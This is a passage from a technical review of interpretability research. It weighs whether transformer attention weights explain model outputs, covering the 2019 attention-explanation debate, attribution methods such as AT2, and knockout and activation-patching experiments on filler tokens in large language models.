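| 72 | 10% | 34% |
| 36 | 18% | 48% |
| 12 | 40% | 67% |
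| 0 | 100% | 84% |

It is hard to justify dropping all the attention to the early prompt, because Bai and colleagues showed that models use information stored in the template of worked examples. But if the first token takes most of the weight, counting all of it is equally hard to justify. If the first token takes 60%, the rest of the early prompt gets 12 points, and filler carries about two thirds of the question content. Without DeepSeek V3's first-token share, we can't tell from the published figures whether most of the content goes through the dots.

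Norm-based weighting could replace the all-or-nothing choice of keeping or dropping the early prompt. If the early prompt's vectors were on average a tenth as long as the others, its 72 points would count as 7.2, and filler's share would be 73%. The length of the dots' vectors matters just as much at the answer position. If the early prompt were dropped and the dots' vectors were a tenth as long as those of the question's words, the 18% on filler would count as 1.8%, and filler's share would fall from 84% to 34%.

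## Whether attention weights explain what a model does

Correcting attention weights for vector length and indirect paths is worthwhile only if the weights have some connection with the model's output. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that connection exists. They first tested small recurrent classifiers, which apply attention once, just before the prediction. Later they tested transformers.

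Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, while a faithful one identifies what actually produced the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

### Attention against other measures of importance

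Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Most of their models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

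For the first test, they compared the weights with gradients (the output's sensitivity to each word). Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means the two measures agree on 67% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The table compares the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Ranges in the table cover the different predicted classes.

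| Task | τ with LSTM | τ with separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | 0.68 |

The difference between the columns suggests that context is a large part of the problem. An LSTM's hidden state at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight there does not necessarily mean that "waste" itself was important.

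A third measure, deleting one word at a time, also agreed only weakly with the LSTM's attention. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletion as the truth, but the gap makes it harder to attribute attention's poor agreement with them to those two measures alone.

The second test replaced a trained model's attention weights but kept its hidden states. In one negative film review, the word "waste" seemed largely responsible for the prediction, judging by the original weights. But randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006.

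They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as two sets can be. The main exception was the notes of patients whom the model predicted to have diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes were decisive. Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to present a map of the original weights as the reason for a prediction, since very different weights would have given nearly the same output.

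### Removing the words with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights at least show which inputs to the attention layer matter. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. This isolates the attention layer, because the hidden states stay the same. Their models classified Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews, with five or ten classes.

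One experiment on models that attend to whole sentences compared removing the sentence with the highest weight with removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had the larger effect, which supports reading the weights as a rough guide to importance. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models typically have ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One reason may be redundancy, since removing one sentence that shows a question is about sports makes little difference if several others show it too.

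To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the prediction changed. A good importance ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight often beat a random order, but ranking by gradient usually did better. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often worked slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

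In models without an encoder, where each vector represents only its own word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Predictions also changed after far fewer removals than with an encoder. This matches the pattern in Jain and Wallace's correlations and again suggests that the mixing before attention is the cause. A recurrent encoder can copy the evidence into the hidden states of many words, so removing most of them may not change the classifier's decision.

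### An alternative has to come from a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the replacement test. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom.

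Suppose the hidden states of three words contribute 2, 1 and 0, before weighting, to the score of a yes-or-no classifier. Attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 1.4, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. An average IMDB review has 179 words. Its 179 weights only have to sum to 1 and keep the score the same, so very different sets of weights can do both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the original and retrained models.

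| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last two tasks, attention contributed almost nothing, so finding other weights that work just as well is weak evidence about attention in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks and kept SST as a borderline case.

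They then trained an adversary, a complete model that has to produce its own alternative weights for every text. Its training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for predictions, $\alpha$ for attention weights, $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. The first term penalises different predictions, and the second rewards different weights. Raising $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the weights.

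Such models exist. On IMDB, one adversary reached an F1 of 0.906, while its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On diabetes, F1 stayed at 0.775 with a difference of 0.409, but fell to 0.690 when the difference grew to 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that weights are easy to manipulate, though much less so than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. Retraining the original model from different random starting points also changed its weights, by a lot for patients without diabetes, so some of the variation that looks adversarial is ordinary variation between training runs.

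Their last test gave the attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without context. On IMDB, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. They take this as evidence that trained attention, unlike the adversary's weights, captures something real about which words matter.

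The test can't detect information that a model has moved from one word to another, which matters for filler. A network without context can use only each word's own content, but the adversary's LSTM may have carried evidence from other words to the ones it attends to. A row of dots would fail the test even if the dots carried information from the question. The low score therefore shows that the attended words are poor evidence by themselves, but the adversary may still have used information stored at those positions.

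Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. If the aim is a plausible rationale, a second rationale doesn't refute the first, and the test should be whether people find it convincing. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) likewise treats attention to the sentences of a legal case as one useful explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

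Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that successful adversaries should make researchers cautious about treating attention weights as a faithful account of what a model does. Still, two models that make the same predictions with different weights may be taking information from different positions. Both sets of weights would then accurately record where each model takes its information from, even though the predictions alone don't determine either set.

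### Low weights and interchangeable weights

A word with a low attention weight may still be important. Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to give little attention to words that they were still using. If the hidden state of a neighbouring word already contains information from such a word, a model can attend to the neighbour instead. A map of its attention would then suggest that the original word played no part.

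Gino Brunner and colleagues (2020) raised another problem: a head may give the same output for different attention weights, even when the value vectors are the same. The changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged form the null space of self-attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists their method, which uses this null space, among the ways of dealing with problems in raw weights.

The argument needs only linear algebra. Let a head attend to $t$ tokens whose value vectors have $d_v$ entries each. A change $\delta_i$ to each weight leaves the output unchanged if

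$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \delta_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{t} \delta_i = 0.$$

These are $d_v + 1$ equations for $t$ unknowns. If $t$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, there are at least $t - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights and still satisfy the equations. Softmax weights are all positive, so small enough changes keep them positive. With 64 entries per value vector and a prompt of 240 tokens, there are at least 175 independent changes.

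This affects individual dots more than the filler segment as a whole. Suppose a hundred dots have identical value vectors. The head's output is then the same however the weight is divided among them, whether one dot gets 18% or each gets 0.18%. Moving weight from the dots to the question usually changes the output, but in a long prompt, some combinations of changes shift weight between segments without affecting it.

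The ambiguity is only in what one can infer from the output. During a given run, a head has one set of weights, which software can record. That record shows where the head read from, but it doesn't show that the answer required those exact weights.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The 2019 results don't carry over directly to transformers. The classifiers in those experiments had one attention layer, or two in the models that attend first to words and then to sentences. A transformer has many heads in every layer, and its later layers process the output of earlier heads. Jain and Wallace also tried the transformer's scaled dot-product formula and got comparable results, but they used it on top of the same encoders. Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter studied only LSTMs.

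The finding on equal weights applies least to transformers. A classifier that can tell hockey from baseball without learned attention is a poor model for a transformer. Bai and colleagues found that blocking a transformer's attention to parts of the worked examples can sharply lower its accuracy.

Short prompts also leave less freedom to choose other attention weights. Replacement weights need to preserve only one number in a yes-or-no classifier, but they would have to preserve a whole vector in every head to leave a transformer's later layers unaffected.

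By contrast, the mixing problem probably gets worse in a transformer, because it recurs in every layer. Pascual and colleagues measured how the link to the original words weakens in BERT. The same effect accounts for the difference between the two encoders in Jain and Wallace's table.

*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues experimented on various language tasks and found that attention weights did correlate with measures of importance. It also warns that the conclusions on both sides rest on few architectures and a narrow set of applications. The answer may therefore depend on the model and the task, so checking the model at hand directly is more useful than a general verdict.

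### Layers and heads in a recent encoder

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports such a check in a transformer. The model, Laya, answers multiple-choice questions about a text. It has 421 million parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads, and unlike DeepSeek V3, it attends in both directions. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about which requests count as billing. A marker token stands before each option, and the model computes the option's score at that marker.

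Each option's name was moved to the next option's description to test whether Laya relies on names or descriptions. A model that relies on descriptions should still choose the same description, while one that uses names as a shortcut should follow the name to its new description. A fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name on 59% of 951 synthetic questions.

They then measured how much attention each marker gives to its option's name and compared this with two interventions:

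- **By layer:** they blocked attention from the markers to the names in four neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much less often the model followed the name. Over 13 such windows, the rank correlation between attention and effect was 0.73.
- **By head:** they replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average, one head at a time, and measured how far the name's advantage in score fell. The rank correlation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11.

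Khan and colleagues call the result for layers only suggestive, because neighbouring windows share two layers and the 13 points are not independent. The 28 layers contain only seven non-overlapping windows of four. Attention also peaked where blocking had little effect. The names received some of their highest shares in layers 5 and 6, but the windows where blocking was effective were in layers 14 to 19.

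The contrast between 0.73 and 0.01 may also overstate how much worse attention works for heads, because the two tests differ in more than scale. Blocking removes only what the markers read from the names, while replacing a head's output removes everything the head does. Other heads that read the same name can also make up for the loss of one head. No single head lowered the shortcut rate by more than 8.8 points, but blocking all heads in layers 14 to 17 lowered it from 67% to 16%. Only 21 heads changed the score gap by more than one logit, so much of the ranking may reflect small differences.

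Heads can also have opposite effects. Layer 16 contains heads that favour the option with the right name and others that work against it. Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight can occur in either kind of head. These opposing effects alone can weaken a correlation between weight and effect, even if every head with a high weight is important.

For segment totals, the most informative comparison is between the parts of the prompt. For each part, the table shows how much attention it receives from the markers in the fine-tuned model and the largest change in the shortcut rate from blocking it in any window.

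| Part of the prompt | Attention from the markers | Largest change in shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 27.4% on average in the middle layers | −2.8 points |
| Text | 3.0% in layer 0, 32.6% in layer 27 | −1.6 points |
| The option's own name | 12.3% on average in its six highest layers, 3.5% elsewhere | −51.9 points |

The question makes up 14.9% of the tokens, so its enrichment in the middle layers is about 1.8. But blocking attention to it in layers 14 to 17 changed the shortcut rate and the accuracy with the original names by less than a point each. Attention to the names was decisive for the shortcut, although its share was much smaller.

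This means that the markers' direct attention to the question and the text was unnecessary on these items. Laya may still use both, because other tokens can pass their content on to the markers, and two further transformer layers mix all the positions before the final scores.

A second fine-tuned version was also trained on examples with changed names, and it followed the name on only 11% of the questions. Yet its attention to names varied across the layers in nearly the same way as the first version's, with a rank correlation of 0.96. When Khan and colleagues blocked its attention to the descriptions, it went back to following the name on well over half of the items. The names still influenced the model, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. The attention weights correctly showed where both versions processed the names, but gave little sign that only the first version usually followed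 them.

These results come from a single architecture and synthetic questions labeled by other language models. Laya also picks from a list of options instead of generating text. The correlations of 0.73 and 0.01 are a reason to test the weights, but they could be different for another model, such as DeepSeek V3.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use interventions to calibrate the weights. They define the influence of a piece of text by how much less likely the model's response becomes without it. Their method, AT2, predicts this influence from attention. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

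$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, M_s^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $M_s^{(\ell,h)}$ is its attention mass in one head, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the ranking is the same as for average attention.

The coefficients can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of four heads, the question received slightly more attention on average than the filler (0.20 vs. 0.17). Counting only the third head would give the question 0.70 and the filler 0.05, while counting only the fourth would give them 0.04 and 0.57.

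Learning the coefficients takes four steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half or so of the tokens from every head, and record how likely the original response remains. Repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, on a logit scale.
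4. Apply the same coefficients to new prompts, without further removals.

The training needs about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, scoring parts of its written reasoning. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how much less likely the response became. In the other, they removed random sets of pieces and checked whether the scores predicted how the sets ranked by their effect on the response's likelihood.

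AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients in both tests. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each response, which takes at least 32 extra runs each time. AT2 still worked on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. It performed similarly whether its training prompts came from a general collection or from the task being tested.

The heads need different coefficients because an average counts them all equally, even when some attend to irrelevant words. For example, when asked for a football player's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and listed his three field goal distances. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those distances in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended mostly to unrelated words.

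AT2 also helped to remove distractors. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, the models answered better when given only the passages that AT2 scored highest. Choosing passages by average attention helped less.

The study confirms the critics' view that raw averages can be badly wrong, and the weights needed thousands of removals to become reliable. It also supports the defenders by showing that the weights contain most of the necessary information. One fixed number per head, about a thousand in total for Llama 3.1 8B, was enough to turn them into good predictions on new text.

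The success of AT2 is compatible with the correlation of 0.01 in Laya, because attention weights may be informative within a head even if they are useless for ranking heads. The Laya correlation is across heads, and it shows that a head with more attention on the names is not necessarily more important. AT2 learns the importance of each head separately, then uses the head's weights to compare different pieces of text.

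AT2's formula counts only attention that comes directly from the response, so it would give a low score to a question that affects the answer only through the filler dots. Its training prompts were also ordinary documents and problems, so measuring filler would require training new coefficients with some of the dots hidden. Even then, the score would predict the effect of removing the dots but would not show what they contain.

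### Claims the weights can support

Attention weights are sound evidence of where a head reads. If the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gives a hundred dots 18% of its weight at layer 40, the heads in that layer give, on average, 18% of their weight to the dots' value vectors. Finding alternative weights would not change this, because it describes the calculation the model carried out.

If every head at the answer position gives a distractor almost no weight, and the distractor's value vectors are not unusually long, the answer position receives little directly from the distractor. The distractor's content may still reach the answer position through other tokens.

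Attention weights don't show what information a head takes from a token. In the Mozart question, a dot might get the same high weight whether it holds 35, the finished sum of 128, or nothing related to Mozart.

Attention weights also don't show whether the model's answer depends on the information a head copies. Suppose the dot does hold 35 and one head copies it to the answer position, while another head copies the same number from the word "Mozart", where an earlier layer has stored it. The first head's weight on the dot correctly reflects a transfer of information, but the model would still answer 128 without that transfer.

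## Testing the reading by intervention

To find out whether the model's answer depends on the 35 at the dot or the 35 at "Mozart", a researcher has to interfere with one copy and see whether the answer changes. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to others. Activation patching keeps those connections open but replaces a position's activations with those from a run on another prompt.

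Researchers have used both methods on filler, and the results seem to conflict. In DeepSeek V3, the filler positions hold information about the question that can change the answer. In Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the experimenters cut it off from the question.

### Blocking one connection at a time

In the relay account, the dots copy from the question and the answer position copies from the dots. The answer position can also attend to the question directly, with or without filler. Knockout tests each of these three connections separately:

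1. Run the same questions with and without filler, and record the gain in accuracy.
2. Choose which positions should lose access (for example, the dots) and which positions they should no longer read (for example, the question).
3. In every layer and head, set the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.
4. Run the filler prompts again and measure how much of the gain is left.
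5. As a control, block a similar number of pairs that shouldn't matter, such as those from the dots to one worked example.
6. If the gain shrinks, block the connection in a few neighbouring layers at a time to find out where it matters.

The last step also shows whether the two legs of the relay happen in the right order of layers, which attention totals leave open.

The "Filler:" label can spoil the test because it comes after the question, so it can copy the question's content and pass it to the dots. A strict test of the first connection therefore also stops the dots from attending to "Filler:". "Answer:" and the template markers can likewise pass the question's content to the answer position, so the test must stop them from attending to the question too.

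The table shows what three hypotheses predict. Under "spare copy", the dots hold information about the question but the model doesn't need it, and the gain has another cause. Under "redistribution", the dots hold nothing about the question and help only by drawing attention away from something harmful.

| Intervention | Relay | Spare copy | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the dots from the question | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Gain stays |
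| Block the answer position from the dots | Gain disappears | Depends on the cause of the gain | Gain disappears |
| Block the answer position from the question | Many answers survive | Many answers survive | Most answers fail |
| Give the dots another question's content | Answer often follows the other question | Answer sometimes follows it | Answer stays the same |

The second row can't distinguish a relay from redistribution, because the softmax spreads the blocked weight over the remaining tokens. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the dots and 20% to the question, blocking the dots raises the question's share to 100%. The head then attends as it would without filler, so the gain should disappear under either hypothesis.

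A variant avoids this by setting the dots' weights to zero after the softmax and leaving the others unchanged. The head in the example would keep its 20% on the question and copy nothing from the dots. The gain should then remain if it comes from redistribution, but not if it comes from a relay. However, the head's weights now sum to 0.2, which never happens in normal use.

Blocking can also put the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training. If the dots can't attend to anything before them, the first dot can attend only to itself, so every head in every layer copies that dot's own value vector with a weight of 1. Heads that would have used the prompt's first token as an attention sink no longer can. A drop in accuracy might come from this disruption rather than from the loss of the question, which is why the control in step 5 matters.

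Blocking a connection can also fail to reveal that the model normally uses it. Other heads may supply the same information by another route, so a gain that survives shows only that the model can do without the blocked connection. DeepSeek V3 solves 54% of one-fact additions without filler. Even if the filler does relay information, blocking that relay may leave accuracy near 54%, because the answer position can still get the information from the question.

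### Replacing what the dots hold

Patching avoids some of these problems, because the new states come from an ordinary run of the same model. To test whether the dots after the Mozart question hold his age at death, one can transplant the dots' part of the KV cache from a question about Haydn:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in the fact, such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" (the target, 128) and "the age at which Haydn died plus 93" (the donor, 170).
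2. Run the donor prompt and save the keys and values at its dots in every layer.
3. Run the target prompt and overwrite the keys and values at its dots with the saved ones.
4. Have the model predict the answer from the altered cache, and check whether it moves from 128 towards 170.

The dots are identical in both prompts, and so is everything before them except the name. If the transplant shifts the answer toward 170 in particular, the dot positions must have stored information about Haydn from the donor's question, and a later position must have read it. One transplant therefore tests both steps of the relay. It doesn't test whether the model needs the relay to answer correctly, because the answer position can still attend directly to the target's question.

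The two prompts should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise the transplanted keys may encode the wrong positions, which could change how much attention they receive.

A common alternative is to patch the residual stream of the dots at a single layer. The dots then continue from the donor's state, but their keys and values in the layers below still come from the target. Repeating the patch at different layers shows at which layers later positions read the dots, whereas transplanting the whole cache shows only whether they read them.

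### What the dots contain in DeepSeek V3

Before transplanting anything, Brauer and colleagues looked for numbers in the residual stream with a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a position's state partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the highest-scoring number was one the calculation needs.

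When the model added two atomic numbers with 10 filler dots, the first addend was clearest in the first few filler positions and the second addend further on. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. When it answered wrongly, the addends were usually still there but the sum was missing.

Brauer and colleagues also pooled the scores across filler positions and the second half of the layers. In DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of the correct answers and 2.0% of the wrong ones. Both addends were in the top two for 34% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones, probably because the sum rarely took one of those places when the answer was wrong. The model therefore seems to fail at adding more often than at recalling the facts. Kimi K2 showed the same contrast.

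In the equations, the prompt contains the starting number, but the model has to work out the middle value of the chain. The middle value was among the top two for 82% of the correct answers, and the starting number for only 2%. So the filler positions hold more than copies of numbers in the question. However, the starting number may have been readable in the first 30 layers, which the pooled scores leave out.

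A Jacobian lens that Brauer and colleagues fitted to DeepSeek V3 found the same peak layer and position as the other lens for both addends and the sum, with accuracies within 2 points. But either lens can decode a number that no later position uses, so these readouts don't distinguish a relay from a spare copy.

### Transplants between questions

For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues made 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They transplanted the cache from one question (the donor) to the other at the filler positions only, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how likely the model was to produce it next. With 100 dots as filler, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. The effect also appeared with counting filler and grew with filler length.

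Similar tests covered the other two number tasks. In the equations, the paired questions used the same arithmetic but had different middle values. In two-fact addition, the paired questions shared only one addend, and the model had answered both correctly. In the table, a full swap means the model's top choice became the donor's answer.

| Task and transplanted positions | Pairs | Starting rank of donor's answer | Ranks gained | Full swaps |
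|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, all filler | 500 | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| Equations, all filler | 409 | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| First of two facts, all 53 positions | 405 | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First of two facts, 12 positions | 405 | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
| First of two facts, the other 41 | 405 | 88 | 12 | 0% |
| Second of two facts, all 53 positions | 436 | 90 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second of two facts, 16 positions | 436 | 90 | 49 | 1.1% |
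| Second of two facts, the other 37 | 436 | 90 | 12 | 0.2% |

General disruption can't easily explain the rise in rank. A transplant that merely made the model unsure might make every plausible number more likely, but it couldn't move them all into the top eleven. The donor's answer differs from pair to pair, so it could rank that high only if the transplanted states made that particular answer more likely. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3's filler positions hold information about the question and that later positions read it.

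It is weaker evidence that the answer depends mainly on the filler. A token at rank 11 has a probability of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%, because ten others are at least as likely. In most pairs, the model didn't switch to the donor's answer. It switched more often, 22% of the time, when it had answered the donor's question correctly and the target's wrongly. The rates are probably low partly because the target's question remains in the prompt and supports the original answer.

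On the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. The other 28% became some third answer. Transplants from donors with the same middle value as the target could show how much of this damage comes from the procedure itself. If they also changed a quarter of the answers, the procedure would be disruptive on its own.

The two-fact transplants test whether the logit lens finds the positions that matter. The 12 positions in the table are those where the first addend was the top number in more than 15% of correct examples, in at least one layer. Transplanting these 12 recovered 93% of the ranks gained by transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. For the second addend, transplanting 16 positions recovered 85%.

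The localisation looks less sharp when measured by full swaps. For the first addend, the 12 positions produced a swap rate of 4.4% (interval 2.5 to 6.7%), about 60% of the 7.4% (4.9 to 10.1%) for the whole filler. The 16 positions produced about 40% as many swaps as the whole filler. The intervals are wide, so the true fractions could be quite different. Ranks also aren't a natural scale, since moving from 90 to 41 may change the probabilities far less than moving from 2 to 1. Reporting the difference in log-probability between the donor's answer and the target's would avoid this problem.

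If the label "Filler:" is among the 12 positions, it could account for part of their effect. Transplanting the label and the dots separately would show how much the dots contribute.

None of the transplants directly tests why filler raises accuracy. The natural test uses the questions that the model gets right only with filler. If blocking the dots from the question makes those answers wrong again and leaves most others unchanged, the relay explains the gain. Brauer and colleagues used transplants rather than knockout, so their results don't rule out a spare copy.

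### Filler that can't read the question

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* includes the missing kind of intervention experiment, but for a different model and task. The experimenters gave 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems to Qwen3-235B and blocked the filler after the question from attending to different parts of the prompt. The table shows the gain from counting filler, in percentage points, when the prompt had no worked examples.

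| Filler can't attend to | Gain without the block | Gain with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier text (first test) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Any earlier text (second test) | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| The question | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Other filler tokens | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| The system prompt | 8.5 | 7.7 |

When the filler positions can't attend to any earlier text, their states are the same for every question, so they can't store a partial product or anything else about the two numbers. Accuracy was still 60.7%, compared with 60.9% without the block and 57.3% without filler. The filler also nearly doubled the probability of the correct answer with or without the block (the log-probability rose by 0.64 and 0.63, respectively). Of the three hypotheses, these results fit redistribution or a spare copy, but not a relay that the gain depends on.

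The smaller differences in the table mean little. The gain without the block should be the same in the last four rows, because the prompts are the same, but it ranges from 5.4 to 8.8 points. The experimenters suggest that filler tokens build on one another, since blocking attention among them lowered accuracy more than blocking the question did. But the two drops differ by only about 2 points, which is less than the 3.4-point spread in the gain without the block.

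Baseline accuracy without filler also varied, from 57.3% in the first test to about 42% in the others, although both baselines are described as zero-shot multiplication on the same model. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between tests. The gain appeared in both tests, which is more convincing than either result alone.

The experiments with ten worked examples are harder to interpret. In one set, digits of pi and counting numbers didn't raise accuracy, so the block had no gain to remove. In another, random numbers raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Blocking their attention to the system prompt lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 64.2%, almost back to the baseline. But blocking their attention to all earlier text, which includes the system prompt, raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.4%. If the filler needed something from the system prompt, the wider block should have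 lowered accuracy too, so these changes may be noise.

In the clear zero-shot result, the blocked filler might still help by acting as an extra attention sink, even if unblocked filler helps in some other way. Filler that can attend only to itself is like the first tokens of a prompt, which tend to become sinks. Measuring the answer position's attention to the filler and the length of the filler's value vectors in both runs would show whether blocking changed the mechanism.

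The experimenters also describe blocking the correct answer's tokens from attending to the filler, but they report no result. If applied after the softmax, this block could help show whether the gain comes from redistributed attention or from position alone. If the filler helps only because it moves the answer further from the question, blocking attention to the filler shouldn't change the gain.

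### Swapping one kind of filler for another

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* also uses activation patching, on the variable-counting task where animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. The experimenters ran each problem with both fillers, copied the residual stream at the animal names into the run with Fibonacci numbers, and did this at one layer at a time. Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap that the patch closes:

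$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}.$$

| Patched layer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching at any layer from 0 to 30 closes over 90% of the gap, and the experimenters conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. The high values at the start are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the residual stream at layer 0 still consists mostly of the tokens themselves. Patching there is nearly the same as typing animal names instead of Fibonacci numbers, which would recover most of the gap wherever the useful computation took place.

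The fall in recovery after layer 30 is more informative. When the patch is applied at layer 50, later positions have already read the Fibonacci states in the layers below and can read the animal states only in the layers above. Recovery drops from 114% at layer 30 to slightly below zero at layer 70, so the answer position probably picks up the relevant difference somewhere between those layers, directly or through the answer label. This range is in the middle of Qwen3-235B's 94 layers.

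Patching a single filler position recovered nothing meaningful, so the difference seems to be spread over many tokens. Results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers, were consistent with this. The experimenters trained the probes to predict the correct count from the average state of the filler. At layer 75, the probes reached 70% accuracy for animal names and 55% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Like the logit lens, a probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

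This experiment differs from the transplants in DeepSeek V3 in what it can show, because a patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs. Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and changed the question, so their transplants carried information about the question. Here, the question stays the same and the filler changes. The animal names may hold a better count of the variables, or they may put the model into a state in which it counts better. The experimenters acknowledge that the early states could steer later computation without containing its results.

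### Can both findings be right?

The transplants and the blocks don't directly contradict each other, because they test different claims. The transplants showed that information in the filler could change DeepSeek V3's answer, while the blocks showed that filler could still help Qwen3-235B without any such information. Both results would appear in a single model if the filler held a spare copy of the information, or if it relayed some information and also redistributed attention.

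The models may really differ, though. Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition in Brauer and colleagues' tests, so perhaps Qwen models don't learn to store intermediate values at filler positions, and their smaller gains come from something else.

The task could matter just as much. One-fact addition has an obvious intermediate value to store, and the answer is short enough for the model to give in one step. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and Qwen3-235B writes each digit as a separate token. After the first digit, it can attend to what it has already written and continue the calculation at new positions. The filler is then only one of several places where the model can calculate, and perhaps not an important one.

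The prompts also differ. DeepSeek V3's prompts included five worked examples with the same filler, which could teach it how to use the dots. The clearest result for Qwen3-235B comes from prompts with no examples. Filler without examples may be more likely to act through redistribution, because nothing in the prompt shows the model that the filler precedes an answer. The ten-example prompts should have tested this, but their gains were too small.

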